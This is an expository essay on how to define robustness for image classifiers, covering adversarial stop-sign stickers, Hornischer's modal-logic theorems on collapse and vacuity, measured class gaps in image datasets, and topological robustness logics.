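# Probabilistic robustness for classifiers: can a robustness requirement tolerate occasional error without becoming trivial?

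## What a robustness claim says, and three ways it can become trivial

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. It is robust if small changes to the input do not change its output. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. In the standard example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers, put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from fifteen combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier, a neural network for American road signs, labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all fifteen photographs, though it had labelled the bare sign "stop" from every position. When the team drove towards the stickered sign with a camera running, the classifier gave the same wrong label to 84.8%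 of the sampled frames.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried a network with a better record. It correctly labelled all but one of their own 181 photographs of stop signs (99.4%), yet a similar arrangement of stickers led it to output "Speed Limit 80" from twelve of the fifteen positions. They had full access to the networks they attacked, and commercial systems have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks of this family on four car models, to hide signs from the cars rather than change their labels. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and vehicle, 28 had no effect, though the other two worked every time. The stop-sign experiment is therefore weak evidence about the danger on present-day roads, but good evidence that a network can classify stop signs almost without error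 and still misclassify one that has a few stickers on it.

### Correct, usually correct, and stable

The input space of a classifier is the set of all inputs it may receive. A greyscale image with n pixels is a list of n numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so the input space for such images is a set of points with n coordinates. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists the usual ways to measure the distance between two images: count the coordinates that differ, add up the differences, take the straight-line distance, or take the largest single difference. The choice affects which changes count as small. A sticker changes a limited number of pixels by a large amount, so the change is modest by the first measure and large by the last. Faint noise over the whole picture changes many pixels slightly, so it is large by the first measure and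 small by the last.

A typical neural network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The inputs that receive a given label form that label's decision region, and the decision boundary is where these regions meet. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes this boundary from the ground-truth boundary, which divides the inputs by their true labels. Ideally the two coincide. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes has to change its output somewhere, and at that boundary a small change to the input can change the output.

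*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, gives the standard definition of accuracy. A classifier's accuracy is the probability that its output equals the true label when an input and its label are drawn together at random from a given probability distribution. Accuracy is therefore always relative to a distribution, and a classifier with 99% accuracy on one hospital's scans may do much worse on another's.

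Suppose a classifier outputs "stop". We can ask whether this output is correct, whether the classifier is usually correct, and whether the output would persist under small changes to the input. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The network that labelled 180 of 181 stop signs correctly was usually right, and it was right about the bare sign, but its output changed when stickers were added. A program that outputs "stop" for every picture has perfectly stable outputs, but most of them are wrong if most signs are not stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues designed the stickered sign to produce a stable error, and the output "Speed Limit 45" persisted through fifteen changes of distance and angle. Stability alone does not show that an output is correct. The usual definitions of robustness compare the output on one input with the output on another, without mentioning the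 true label.

The word "robust" also leaves a good deal unsaid until one specifies what is to stay stable and under which changes. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a general definition with four parts. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, the *modifier* is the thing that changes, the *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is the amount by which the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

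for all m in D: d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α

where d measures how far apart two states of the target are. In the stop-sign case the target is the output, the modifier is the surface of the sign, and the domain is some set of sticker patterns.

What the tolerance means depends on the target. If the target is a single label, the distance is 0 when the label stays the same and 1 when it changes, so a tolerance below 1 forbids every change of label and a tolerance of 1 permits every change. If the target is the classifier's accuracy in deployment, the tolerance can be a drop of, say, two percentage points. Freiesleben and Grote expect it to be tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. For either target, the definition covers *every* change in the domain, and they say explicitly that a single outlying scenario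 can break robustness. Probabilistic robustness relaxes this requirement by permitting error on a share of nearby cases. That share is also called the "tolerance", but it is a different quantity from α.

### From one input to all of them

Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, is the usual tool for claims about alternatives to the actual situation, including claims about what would persist under small changes. Its standard semantics evaluates sentences at possible worlds, or ways things could be, and specifies which worlds are accessible from which. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, the philosopher Levin Hornischer (2025) treats inputs as worlds. The inputs accessible from the actual input are those relevantly similar to it, called the *nearby cases*. A *behaviour*, written φ (phi), is a statement about what the classifier does on an input, for example "it outputs 2".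 The notation is as follows.

| Written | In words |
|---|---|
| M, s ⊨ φ | on input s, the classifier M shows behaviour φ |
| ¬φ | the classifier does not show φ |
| φ → ψ | if the classifier shows φ, it also shows ψ |
| □φ ("box φ") | φ persists in the nearby cases |
| ◇φ ("diamond φ") | φ is not robustly absent; an abbreviation of ¬□¬φ |

All of this concerns behaviour that an outside observer can record. "It outputs 2" can be true even when the picture shows a 7. Hornischer adds that ¬φ means only that the classifier does not show φ, not that it has classified the input as some opposite of φ.

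The less familiar operator is the diamond. ◇φ means that φ is not robustly absent, that is, its absence does not persist. For example, a classifier might output 1 for an image of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. If φ is "it outputs 7", then φ is absent, but slightly lengthening the top stroke would change the output to 7, so ◇φ holds. If "persists" means "holds in every nearby case", then ◇φ means "some nearby case shows φ". On weaker readings of "persists", that paraphrase fails, but "not robustly absent" remains correct.

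Nearby cases can differ in more than their inputs. Hornischer lets a state include the network's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. A nearby case may then be the same picture given to a network with slightly different weights, such as the network that would have resulted if the training data had come in a different order.

A classifier is *locally robust* in a behaviour at an input if it shows the behaviour there (φ) and the behaviour persists in the nearby cases (□φ). Both conditions are needed because, on some readings of "persists", □φ can be true at an input where φ is false. Local robustness concerns one input at a time, but someone who wants to deploy a classifier will also care about inputs that nobody has tested. They need *global robustness*, which requires φ → □φ to hold on every allowed input, so that the classifier is locally robust wherever it shows the behaviour.

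Global robustness in this sense applies to one behaviour at a time and places no demand on inputs where that behaviour is absent. Other writers define it for all labels at once. Izza and Marques-Silva, for example, require that no two inputs within a fixed distance of each other receive different labels. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that the literature has no agreed definition. Writers also disagree about which inputs should count. Hornischer restricts the requirement to realistic images, arguing that robustness on arbitrary arrays of pixels may be too much to ask. Izza and Marques-Silva by default count every point of the input space, since the rigorous verification methods they discuss do so implicitly.

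### Collapse, vacuity and redundancy

A robustness requirement can become trivial in three ways: no useful classifier meets it, every classifier meets it, or the classifiers that meet it differ from those that fail it only in accuracy.

*Collapse* occurs when a requirement is so strong that a program can meet it only by behaving the same way on all connected inputs. Two inputs are connected if a chain of nearby cases leads from one to the other. For example, a program that outputs "stop" for every picture passes, while every program that tells stop signs from other signs fails. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, consider it clear that local robustness with a fixed distance cannot hold at every point unless the model is degenerate, because some points will always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Hornischer proves a similar result by stepping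 along such a chain, under assumptions discussed in the next section. Freiesleben and Grote make a related remark in causal terms: if a target is stable under every possible change to the modifier, then the modifier is not a cause of the target, and the target is trivially robust to it.

Constant classifiers pass almost any test of stability, so the fact that they satisfy a robustness definition is not in itself an objection to it. A definition collapses when only trivial classifiers can satisfy it. Leino and colleagues propose a definition that allows a classifier to abstain near its boundaries, and they note that a classifier that always abstains satisfies it trivially. Their definition does not collapse, because classifiers that draw real distinctions can also satisfy it.

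*Vacuity* is the opposite failure, in which every classifier counts as robust. Suppose robustness requires only that each output stay the same within some positive distance of the input, however small, and that this distance may differ between inputs. Hornischer considers a network that computes a score between 0 and 1 and outputs "stop" when the score exceeds 0.9. In typical networks the score varies continuously with the pixels, so even if it is 0.9001, a small enough change to the picture will keep it above 0.9. Every network of this type then counts as robust in outputting "stop", however badly it was trained, including the network that the stickers fooled.

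*Redundancy* is easier to overlook because a redundant requirement does separate good classifiers from bad ones, but only by their accuracy. Suppose that every input counts as a nearby case of every other, with the same probabilities that define accuracy, and let the behaviour be "it outputs the true label". Then "this behaviour persists on more than 95% of nearby cases" means only that accuracy exceeds 95%. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness does not reduce to generalization, by which they mean low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. They consider good generalization necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because it provides assurance only in a static environment, whereas robustness concerns change. Their argument is persuasive about the concept, but a particular definition of robustness can still turn into a measure of accuracy if it averages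 over too many cases or the wrong ones.

Avoiding collapse means weakening the requirement, but a requirement that is too weak is vacuous or redundant. Ideally, the requirement would admit a classifier that is sometimes wrong, usually right, and not right by luck. The last condition is the hardest to express. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays and owed its good results to incidental features of the images, such as hooks at their edges. Its diagnoses were often correct, but those features have nothing to do with pneumonia and may well be missing at the next hospital. Hornischer compares correct but fragile classification to Bertrand Russell's case of a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock and would have been wrong a minute earlier. Epistemologists try to exclude such luck with conditions on knowledge called safety (the belief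 could not easily have been false) and sensitivity (had the claim been false, the person would not have believed it).

### A row of 100 inputs

A small artificial case lets us compare definitions without the complications of real images. It has 100 inputs in a row, numbered 1 to 100, so input 30 is next to inputs 29 and 31. Inputs 1 to 50 truly have the label p and the rest do not. The classifier behaves as follows.

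| Inputs | True label | Classifier's output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | p | p | yes |
| 25 | p | not p | no |
| 26 to 50 | p | p | yes |
| 51 to 100 | not p | not p | yes |

If all inputs are equally likely, the classifier is 99% accurate, with one isolated error on input 25. If input 25 made up half of the inputs it received, it would be only 50% accurate, even though it would still classify every input the same way.

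The true label changes once along the row, between 50 and 51. The classifier's output correctly changes there too, but it also changes between 24 and 25 and again between 25 and 26, where it should not. The classifier is correct on inputs 24 and 26, which are next to a mistake. It is also correct on input 50, but p would be a mistake on input 51. A definition of robustness must specify how to treat inputs 24, 26 and 50, as well as the long stretches of the row where neighbouring outputs are the same.

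## Requiring stability in every nearby case

The simplest way to make "persists in the nearby cases" precise is to fix a distance and require the behaviour at every input within it. Let d(s, s′) be the distance between two inputs, and let ε (epsilon) be a positive number, the same for all inputs. Then:

□φ holds at s if and only if φ holds at every allowed input s′ with d(s, s′) < ε.

Hornischer calls this the uniform notion of robustness and notes that researchers in formal verification use it. In his example, he uses the straight-line distance between images and sets ε to 0.1.

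Every input is at distance 0 from itself, so on this definition □φ cannot hold where φ fails. Global robustness requires □φ wherever φ holds. This condition is much stronger than it looks, because it also applies to each input within ε, so φ must hold at that input's neighbours too.

### Why only constant behaviour passes

A set of inputs is path-connected if one can continuously change any member into any other without leaving the set. Hornischer's first theorem is that if the allowed inputs are path-connected, a globally robust behaviour holds on all of them or on none. He states it for "trustworthy" behaviour, which he assumes is robust, but the proof uses only the robustness.

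1. Suppose that φ is globally robust, that it holds at an input s, and that it fails at an input s′.
2. Since the inputs are path-connected, there is a continuous path p with p(0) = s and p(1) = s′. One can think of it as a film that starts with one picture and ends with the other.
3. A continuous path over a finite stretch of time is *uniformly* continuous (the Heine–Cantor theorem). So there is some δ > 0 such that any two moments less than δ apart show pictures less than ε apart.
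4. Choose a whole number N so large that 1/N < δ, and take the pictures at times 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Call them s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Each is less than ε from the next.
5. The behaviour holds at s₀, which is s. By global robustness, □φ holds there too. Since s₁ is less than ε away, φ holds at s₁.
6. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂, and eventually to s_N. But s_N is s′, where φ fails, so the three suppositions in step 1 cannot all be true.

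A smaller ε requires more steps, but the number of steps is always finite, so the argument holds for every positive ε. It also holds regardless of how the classifier is designed or trained.

Step 3 assumes that a smooth film is also smooth when distance is measured by d. This holds for straight-line distance and for the largest single difference, but not for the number of changed pixels, since slightly dimming the whole picture changes every pixel at once. To cover such cases, Hornischer notes in a footnote that the proof needs only a chain of allowed inputs from s to s′ in which each input counts as similar to the next.

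The row of 100 inputs supplies such a chain. Let two inputs be similar if they are next to each other, and let φ be "it outputs p". The classifier outputs p on input 1. If this behaviour were globally robust, the classifier would also output p on input 2, then on input 3, and so on up to input 100. But the condition φ → □φ fails at inputs 24 and 26, because their shared neighbour 25 receives the output "not p", and it fails again at input 50. Correcting the mistake on input 25 repairs 24 and 26 but not 50, where the true label changes, so even a perfect classifier must change its output there and fail the requirement. Only classifiers that output p on every input or on none meet the requirement, and these are 50% accurate if all inputs are equally likely.

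### The comparison with Williamson's argument

Hornischer notes that his proof resembles an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about self-knowledge. A condition is *luminous* if anyone who is in it is also in a position to know that they are. Williamson argues that feeling cold, which seems luminous, is not. Suppose a person feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and divide the morning into milliseconds. If feeling cold is luminous, she can know in the first millisecond that she feels cold. For this knowledge to have a reliable basis, she must also feel cold one millisecond later, when her situation is almost exactly the same. Repeating this step for every millisecond implies that she feels cold at noon, which is false. So at some point in the morning she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

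If we read □φ as "she is in a position to know φ", the two arguments have the same form. Each moves along a series of states by alternately applying the premise φ → □φ and a principle that leads from □φ in one state to φ in the next.

The arguments differ in the support for their second principle. For a classifier, the step from □φ at one input to φ at the next is true by the definition of □. For Williamson it is a substantive claim about knowledge, and a critic may deny that knowing one feels cold now depends on how one will feel a millisecond later. "Feels cold" is also vague, so one might suspect a version of the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The theorem avoids this suspicion because a program either outputs 2 or does not. But Williamson's argument needs only one series of states from cold to hot, such as a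 person goes through on an ordinary morning, whereas the theorem needs a chain between any two allowed inputs.

### Do realistic inputs connect?

If every array of pixel values is an allowed input, as Izza and Marques-Silva assume by default, the chain certainly exists, because one can fade any picture into any other by moving each pixel steadily from its old value to its new one. Hornischer, however, applies the requirement only to realistic images, and a fade from a dog to a fish passes through a double exposure, which isn't realistic. He finds it somewhat plausible intuitively that realistic images are path-connected too, but he does not argue for it. This is easy to believe for handwriting, because someone can lengthen the top stroke of a 1 little by little until it is a 7, and a person might have written the digit at every stage.

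*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) offers some indirect evidence about photographs. The researchers used neural networks trained against small attacks to compute small changes to photographs of animals. They showed people the results for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The largest changes had a straight-line length of 30, well below the usual distance between two natural images. With these, about 90% of the answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

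So a short route can lead from a picture that people see as a dog to one that they see as a cat. It is less clear whether the pictures along the route are realistic. The participants had to pick one of nine labels after a glimpse, so they would have picked one even for a picture that looked like no animal in particular. The experiment makes the theorem's premise more plausible for photographs but does not establish it.

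If the premise fails, a weaker result still holds. Hornischer sorts the allowed inputs into clusters, where two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain with steps shorter than ε joins them. A globally robust behaviour must be constant within each cluster but may differ between clusters. If no cluster contains both stop signs and other signs, a classifier can be uniformly robust and make no mistakes. Hornischer grants that triviality is harmless, even welcome, in such a case, but objects that many tasks do not divide this way because some inputs have both positive and negative examples within ε.

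Clean separation between the classes prevents collapse, but the requirement still does not tolerate an occasional error. Suppose that only inputs 1 to 40 and 61 to 100 in the row are allowed. No chain of single steps crosses the gap, so a classifier may output p below it and "not p" above it. Our classifier is right on 79 of the 80 allowed inputs, but because of its one mistake, on input 25, it still does not count as globally robust in outputting p.

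### Measured gaps between classes

Whether the classes in real data lie far enough apart is partly an empirical question. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a dataset *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. In each of four image datasets, they searched for the closest pair with different labels and compared the distance between them with the size of attack that researchers usually test. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurement and added two datasets. For one of these, CIFAR-100, their table lists the attack size that *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats as too small to see.

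| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Gaps measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | Yang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | Yang and colleagues |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | Yang and colleagues |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | Yang and colleagues |
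| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.114 | Park and colleagues |
| STL10 (pictures) | – | 0.369 | 0.345 | Park and colleagues |

In every row that lists an attack size, the smallest gap is more than twice that size, though only slightly for CIFAR-100. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few such exceptions.

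Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a picture less than r away from some picture of a stop sign must be more than r away from every picture of another class. A program that assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member will therefore classify every picture in the classes correctly, along with every alteration smaller than r. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports similar theoretical work, in which the best possible classifier becomes more robust as the distance between two classes grows.

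This does not conflict with Hornischer's theorem, because Yang and colleagues require stability only around the images in the classes, while global robustness also requires it around the altered images if these count as allowed inputs. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. If we allow every image within 0.031 of a training image, the gap shrinks to 0.150. If we then allow every image within 0.031 of those, it shrinks to 0.088, and after a third round it is 0.026. That is less than the size of one attack, so a chain of allowed images now joins the pair, and a globally robust behaviour must be the same on both. Whether uniform robustness collapses on CIFAR-10 depends on how many altered images we count as inputs.

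A gap between two classes also does not mean that each class forms a compact group. Park and colleagues found that within a class the greatest distance between two images was 1.0, the largest possible, in all five collections they examined. A new image may therefore lie closer to a training image from the wrong class than to any from its own. When they classified test images by the nearest training image, about 21% of the MNIST digits and 82% of the CIFAR-10 images came out wrong. (Their table calls these figures accuracies, but their discussion treats them as error rates, and only that reading makes sense.)

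Park and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the input space. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues is defined using the whole of each class, and they note that it differs from a nearest-neighbour program with a finite sample. The high error rates show that a robust classifier is hard to learn from examples, but they don't rule out that one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

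A more serious problem is that the gaps themselves depend on which pictures somebody happened to collect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole distributions, but add that images of different classes that lie close together must be rare, since the test sets contain none. But Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately produced such images. They altered 100 MNIST digits to change what a human reader would see, and counted an attempt as successful if at least about 70% of readers agreed on a new digit. When no pixel changed by more than 0.3, their automated method succeeded for 21% of the digits and changes by hand succeeded for 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

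These distances are small compared with the gap of 0.737 in the table. They matter because some researchers use the gap to choose ε. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, add random noise of up to half the smallest gap, reasoning that a classifier could in principle avoid any resulting loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, that is 27 of the 255 brightness steps. For MNIST, the same rule would give an ε of about 0.37, but people read some of the altered digits differently at distances well below that.

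A classifier that kept its output over the whole distance would then make mistakes because it was stable. Tramèr and colleagues found such a classifier. It was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with human readers 60% of the time when the alterations were automatic, but only 12% when they were made by hand. This is a small-scale version of the chain argument, because a fixed distance that is too large carries the output across a boundary where it should change.

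Larger attacks can make the requirement impossible to meet, despite the measured gaps between differently labelled images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* also considers changes of 16 steps out of 255, or about 0.063, on CIFAR-100. The closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.067 apart, so some altered images are within 0.063 of both. A classifier would have to give such an image both labels to meet the requirement, but it can give only one.

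### Letting the distance vary

Uniform robustness goes wrong near the boundary, where it insists on the same distance as everywhere else. Hornischer's first alternative is to let the distance depend on the input:

□φ holds at s if and only if there is some ε > 0 such that φ holds at every allowed input s′ with d(s, s′) < ε.

The uniform definition requires a single ε that works for all inputs, while this *non-uniform* definition requires only that each input have some ε that works for it. Hornischer notes that philosophers working on knowledge and vagueness have made the same move, since a "margin for error" can also be fixed or variable.

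To see how this stops the chain, suppose a program takes numbers from 0 to 1 and outputs "yes" below 0.5 and "no" from 0.5 upwards. The output "yes" persists for a distance of 0.1 at 0.4, 0.01 at 0.49, and 0.001 at 0.499. Each step of the chain must be shorter than the remaining distance to the boundary, so no finite number of steps reaches it. The output "yes" is now globally robust without being constant.

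The definition can be restated in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and continuity without necessarily using distances. A set is *open* if each of its members has some margin around it that also lies in the set. A behaviour is globally robust in the non-uniform sense exactly when the inputs that show it form an open set. For example, the numbers below 0.5 form an open set, but the numbers from 0.5 upwards do not, because numbers below 0.5 come arbitrarily close to it. Hornischer sees an advantage in this reading, since all distances that come from a norm, such as straight-line distance or the largest single difference, give the same open sets. Researchers can therefore agree on which behaviours are robust even if they disagree on how to measure the distance between two images.

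In the example, the output "no" is not robust. More generally, a program with two possible outputs on a path-connected space cannot be robust in both unless it is constant, because such a space cannot be split into two non-empty, disjoint open sets. But the failure in the example occurs only at the input 0.5. Changing a "less than" to a "less than or equal to" would give 0.5 the other output, and then "no" would be robust and "yes" would not. A definition this sensitive to the treatment of one input probably does not capture what people worry about when they deploy a classifier.

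### Every continuous network passes

The example of Hornischer's stop-sign network, with its cut-off at a score of 0.9, already showed that non-uniform robustness is too weak. Topology explains why the same problem affects every continuous network. The scores above 0.9 form an open set, so the pictures to which a continuous network gives those scores also form an open set. The output "stop" is therefore robust in this non-uniform sense, even if the network's weights are random.

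The guaranteed distance ε can be very small. Suppose that the score changes by at most 10 for each unit of distance. For a picture that scores 0.9001, the argument then guarantees stability only over a distance of 0.00001. The smallest possible change to one pixel of an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no digital image except the original.

The row of 100 inputs shows the same thing without a network. If ε is 0.5, no input has another within range, so every classifier on the row is non-uniformly robust, even one that outputs p on odd numbers and "not p" on even ones.

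*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes networks that each distinguish two kinds of CIFAR-10 image. On average, the networks classified 94% of test images correctly, but about 79% of test images were vulnerable to attack. The non-uniform definition still counts every one of these networks as robust if they are continuous and have a strict cut-off, as is typical.

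### Two replies

Hornischer agrees that a range below computer precision is useless in practice, but he points out that requiring a minimum range brings the original problem back. If every input must have a range of at least 0.01, then 0.01 works for all inputs, and the chain argument applies with steps shorter than 0.01.

One can instead report the range without requiring any particular value. Hornischer mentions the average, over inputs, of the largest distance for which the behaviour persists. This average does distinguish between classifiers. On the row, we can count the steps from each input with output p to the nearest input with a different output. The average is 25.5 steps for a perfect classifier and about 9.6 for the classifier with one mistake on input 25. The mistake lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but it reduces the average by more than half because it lies in the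 middle of the inputs labelled p. Someone still has to decide how large the average should be.

Hornischer also suggests replacing the notion of nearness. The open sets of ordinary geometry reflect pixel values, and human similarity may have a different structure. He expects it to be coarser, so that every set that is open under human similarity is also open in the ordinary sense, but some ordinary open sets are not open under human similarity. The region where a badly trained network outputs "stop" might then not be open, and the argument from continuity would no longer apply.

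Such a notion of similarity would be useful, but nobody has defined one. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues shows why pixel distance is a poor guide. At the same pixel distance, the changes computed by an ordinary network hardly affected what people saw, while those computed by the attack-resistant networks altered it drastically. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also finds that the direction of a change matters as much as its size, and describes how to measure perceptual distance as an open problem.

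Tramèr and colleagues give a theoretical reason for pessimism. Suppose we had a distance measure that always placed a picture closer to pictures with the same true label than to pictures with a different one. We could then label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task. This result does not rule out Hornischer's proposal, because it concerns a distance that agrees perfectly with human labels, whereas he needs only a suitable family of open sets. But it does suggest that specifying the right notion of similarity would involve solving much of the classification task.

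### Choosing the open sets by hand

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, develop a logic for this suggestion. They agree with Hornischer that ordinary geometry makes too many classifiers robust, so they let the person who builds the model, the *modeller*, decide which sets of inputs are open. The formula ℛφ ("robustly φ") holds at an input if the classifier shows φ throughout some open set containing that input. This is Hornischer's topological box with a different choice of open sets. It follows that if ℛφ holds at an input, φ and ℛℛφ hold there too.

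The added conditional φ ⇛ ψ is read "φ robustly implies ψ". It is true if the classifier shows φ robustly on at least one input, and shows ψ on every input where it shows φ robustly. The first condition prevents a behaviour that is never robust from robustly implying everything. As a result, even φ ⇛ φ is false if φ is never robust.

The worked example has eight images of handwritten digits. The classifier labels images 1 to 5 as 8 and images 6 to 8 as 7. It also detects two clear circles in images 1 to 3, and a straight line in images 1, 2, 6 and 8. The modeller marks images 1 to 3 as clear cases of an 8, and the only open sets are this group, the whole collection and the empty set. The ordinary conditional "if it is an 8, it has two circles" fails at image 4, a borderline 8 without two clear circles. "8 robustly implies two circles" is true, because all three clear cases have two circles.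 "8 robustly implies a straight line" is false, because image 3 has no straight line. "7 robustly implies a straight line" is also false, because no image is robustly a 7.

Pichler and Tagliaferri show that the conditional can be defined using ℛ and an operator for "on every input", so it doesn't express anything new. They provide a convenient way to state a common kind of claim, and a set of axioms that they prove complete for topological models in general. They leave open whether a similar result holds for ordinary Euclidean space.

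Their *minimal robust models* are meant to specify where the open sets come from. For each label p, the modeller picks out a set of clear cases, all of which the classifier must label p. The model then contains only these sets and those that can be built from them by taking overlaps and unions. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that this is the strictest model consistent with the modeller's choices, meaning that as few classifications as possible count as robust. At the other extreme, if every set is open, every classification is robust, as on the row with a range of 0.5. Since nobody can list all the clear cases of a stop sign, they propose marking some training images as "robust stop sign" and others as "stop sign", and letting a classifier learn the two regions, one inside the other.

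This avoids both collapse and vacuity, since some 8s in the example are robust and others are not. But it may be redundant. Calling image 1 robustly an 8 just means that the classifier outputs 8 on images 1, 2 and 3, which is accuracy on a short list of easy cases. The claim concerns small changes only if the list contains the changed images. If we use a second label to supply those images, the claim depends on whether the classifier has learned that label robustly, which is what we wanted to find out.

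Pichler and Tagliaferri intend the approach to permit some errors, so that a modeller may insist on correct answers for clear stop signs and not care about parking signs. It allows any number of errors outside the clear cases but none among them. If a modeller marks inputs 1 to 40 of the row as clear cases of p, the mistake on input 25 violates the condition. If she leaves out 25, input 24 counts as robust although the classifier is wrong about its neighbour, because the minimal model does not record that the two are neighbours. She could leave out 24 and 26 as well, but only if she already knew where the mistake was.

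## Four plausible principles that cannot all hold

Robustness was too strong a requirement with a fixed distance and too weak with one that could shrink without limit. Hornischer's second theorem restricts the search for a definition between these two, because it does not depend on any particular definition. He lists four principles that robust and trustworthy behaviour seemingly must satisfy, and proves that together they imply that trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary. *Dynamical Systems via Domains* (Hornischer 2021) gives an earlier version of the argument, about stability in general.

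Hornischer avoids choosing a definition by leaving □ uninterpreted and writing down laws, which are statements that hold on every allowed input. Logicians did the same with necessity before they had a formal semantics for it. He also leaves open which behaviours are trustworthy, because he suspects that trustworthiness in general is as hard to define as knowledge. If "it outputs 2" is trustworthy, one can rely on the picture really showing a 2. He lets T stand for the set of trustworthy behaviours and only makes assumptions about it. Finally, Eφ means that φ holds on at least one allowed input.

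### What the principles require

*Factivity* is the least controversial of the four:

□φ → φ, for every behaviour φ.

If a classifier robustly outputs 2 on a picture, then it outputs 2 on that picture. This principle is plausible on almost any meaning of "similar", because an input surely counts as similar to itself. But probabilistic readings of □ can violate it. Suppose a behaviour persists at input 25 of the row if it holds on more than 60% of inputs 24, 25 and 26. The classifier outputs p on inputs 24 and 26 but "not p" on input 25, so "it outputs p" persists at input 25 even though it is false there.

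For this reason Hornischer also proves the theorem from a weaker assumption, *Weak-factivity*:

□◇φ → ◇φ and □φ → ◇φ, for every φ in T.

◇φ means that φ is not robustly absent, so the law □φ → ◇φ means that φ and ¬φ are never both robust at the same input. On a probabilistic reading, any threshold of at least one half guarantees this. The law □◇φ → ◇φ is Factivity restricted to statements that begin with a diamond. Roughly, if a 7 is within easy reach of nearly every slight variation of a picture, it should be within easy reach of the picture itself. Factivity implies both laws. To derive the first, note that □φ implies φ by Factivity. If φ holds, □¬φ cannot, since it would imply ¬φ, and so ◇φ holds.

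*Robustness* is the condition that the previous section called global robustness, now as a requirement on trust:

φ → □φ, for every φ in T.

A European Commission expert group also lists robustness, alongside lawfulness and ethics, among the requirements for trustworthy AI. Hornischer supports the principle with an analogy to Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge. A network's output "stop" may be correct, which corresponds to truth, and result from long training, which corresponds to justification. But if a few stickers on the sign would have changed the output, we still hesitate to trust it.

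*Countermodels* is a minimal requirement of falsifiability:

¬φ → E□¬φ, for every φ in T.

If the classifier fails to show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, then there is an input on which it robustly fails to show it. A borderline digit that would become a 7 with a slightly longer top stroke is a poor example of a non-7, but the principle requires only that a better example exist. A clearly written 2 or a completely black image would do. If the classifier did not robustly avoid outputting 7 even on these, we would hardly trust its 7s. The principle is easier to satisfy if a state includes the network as well as the image, because the example can then come from any network.

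*Moore-closure* takes more explaining. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave his name to sentences such as "it is raining, but I do not know it". Such a sentence can be true, but the speaker can never know it, because knowing it would involve knowing that it is raining. If we replace knowledge with robustness, we get sentences such as

¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ,

which means that the classifier does not show φ, but not robustly so. According to Hornischer, on such an input someone could trick the classifier into φ by presenting a very similar input instead. The *dual Moore sentence* of φ denies this:

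φ ∨ □¬φ.

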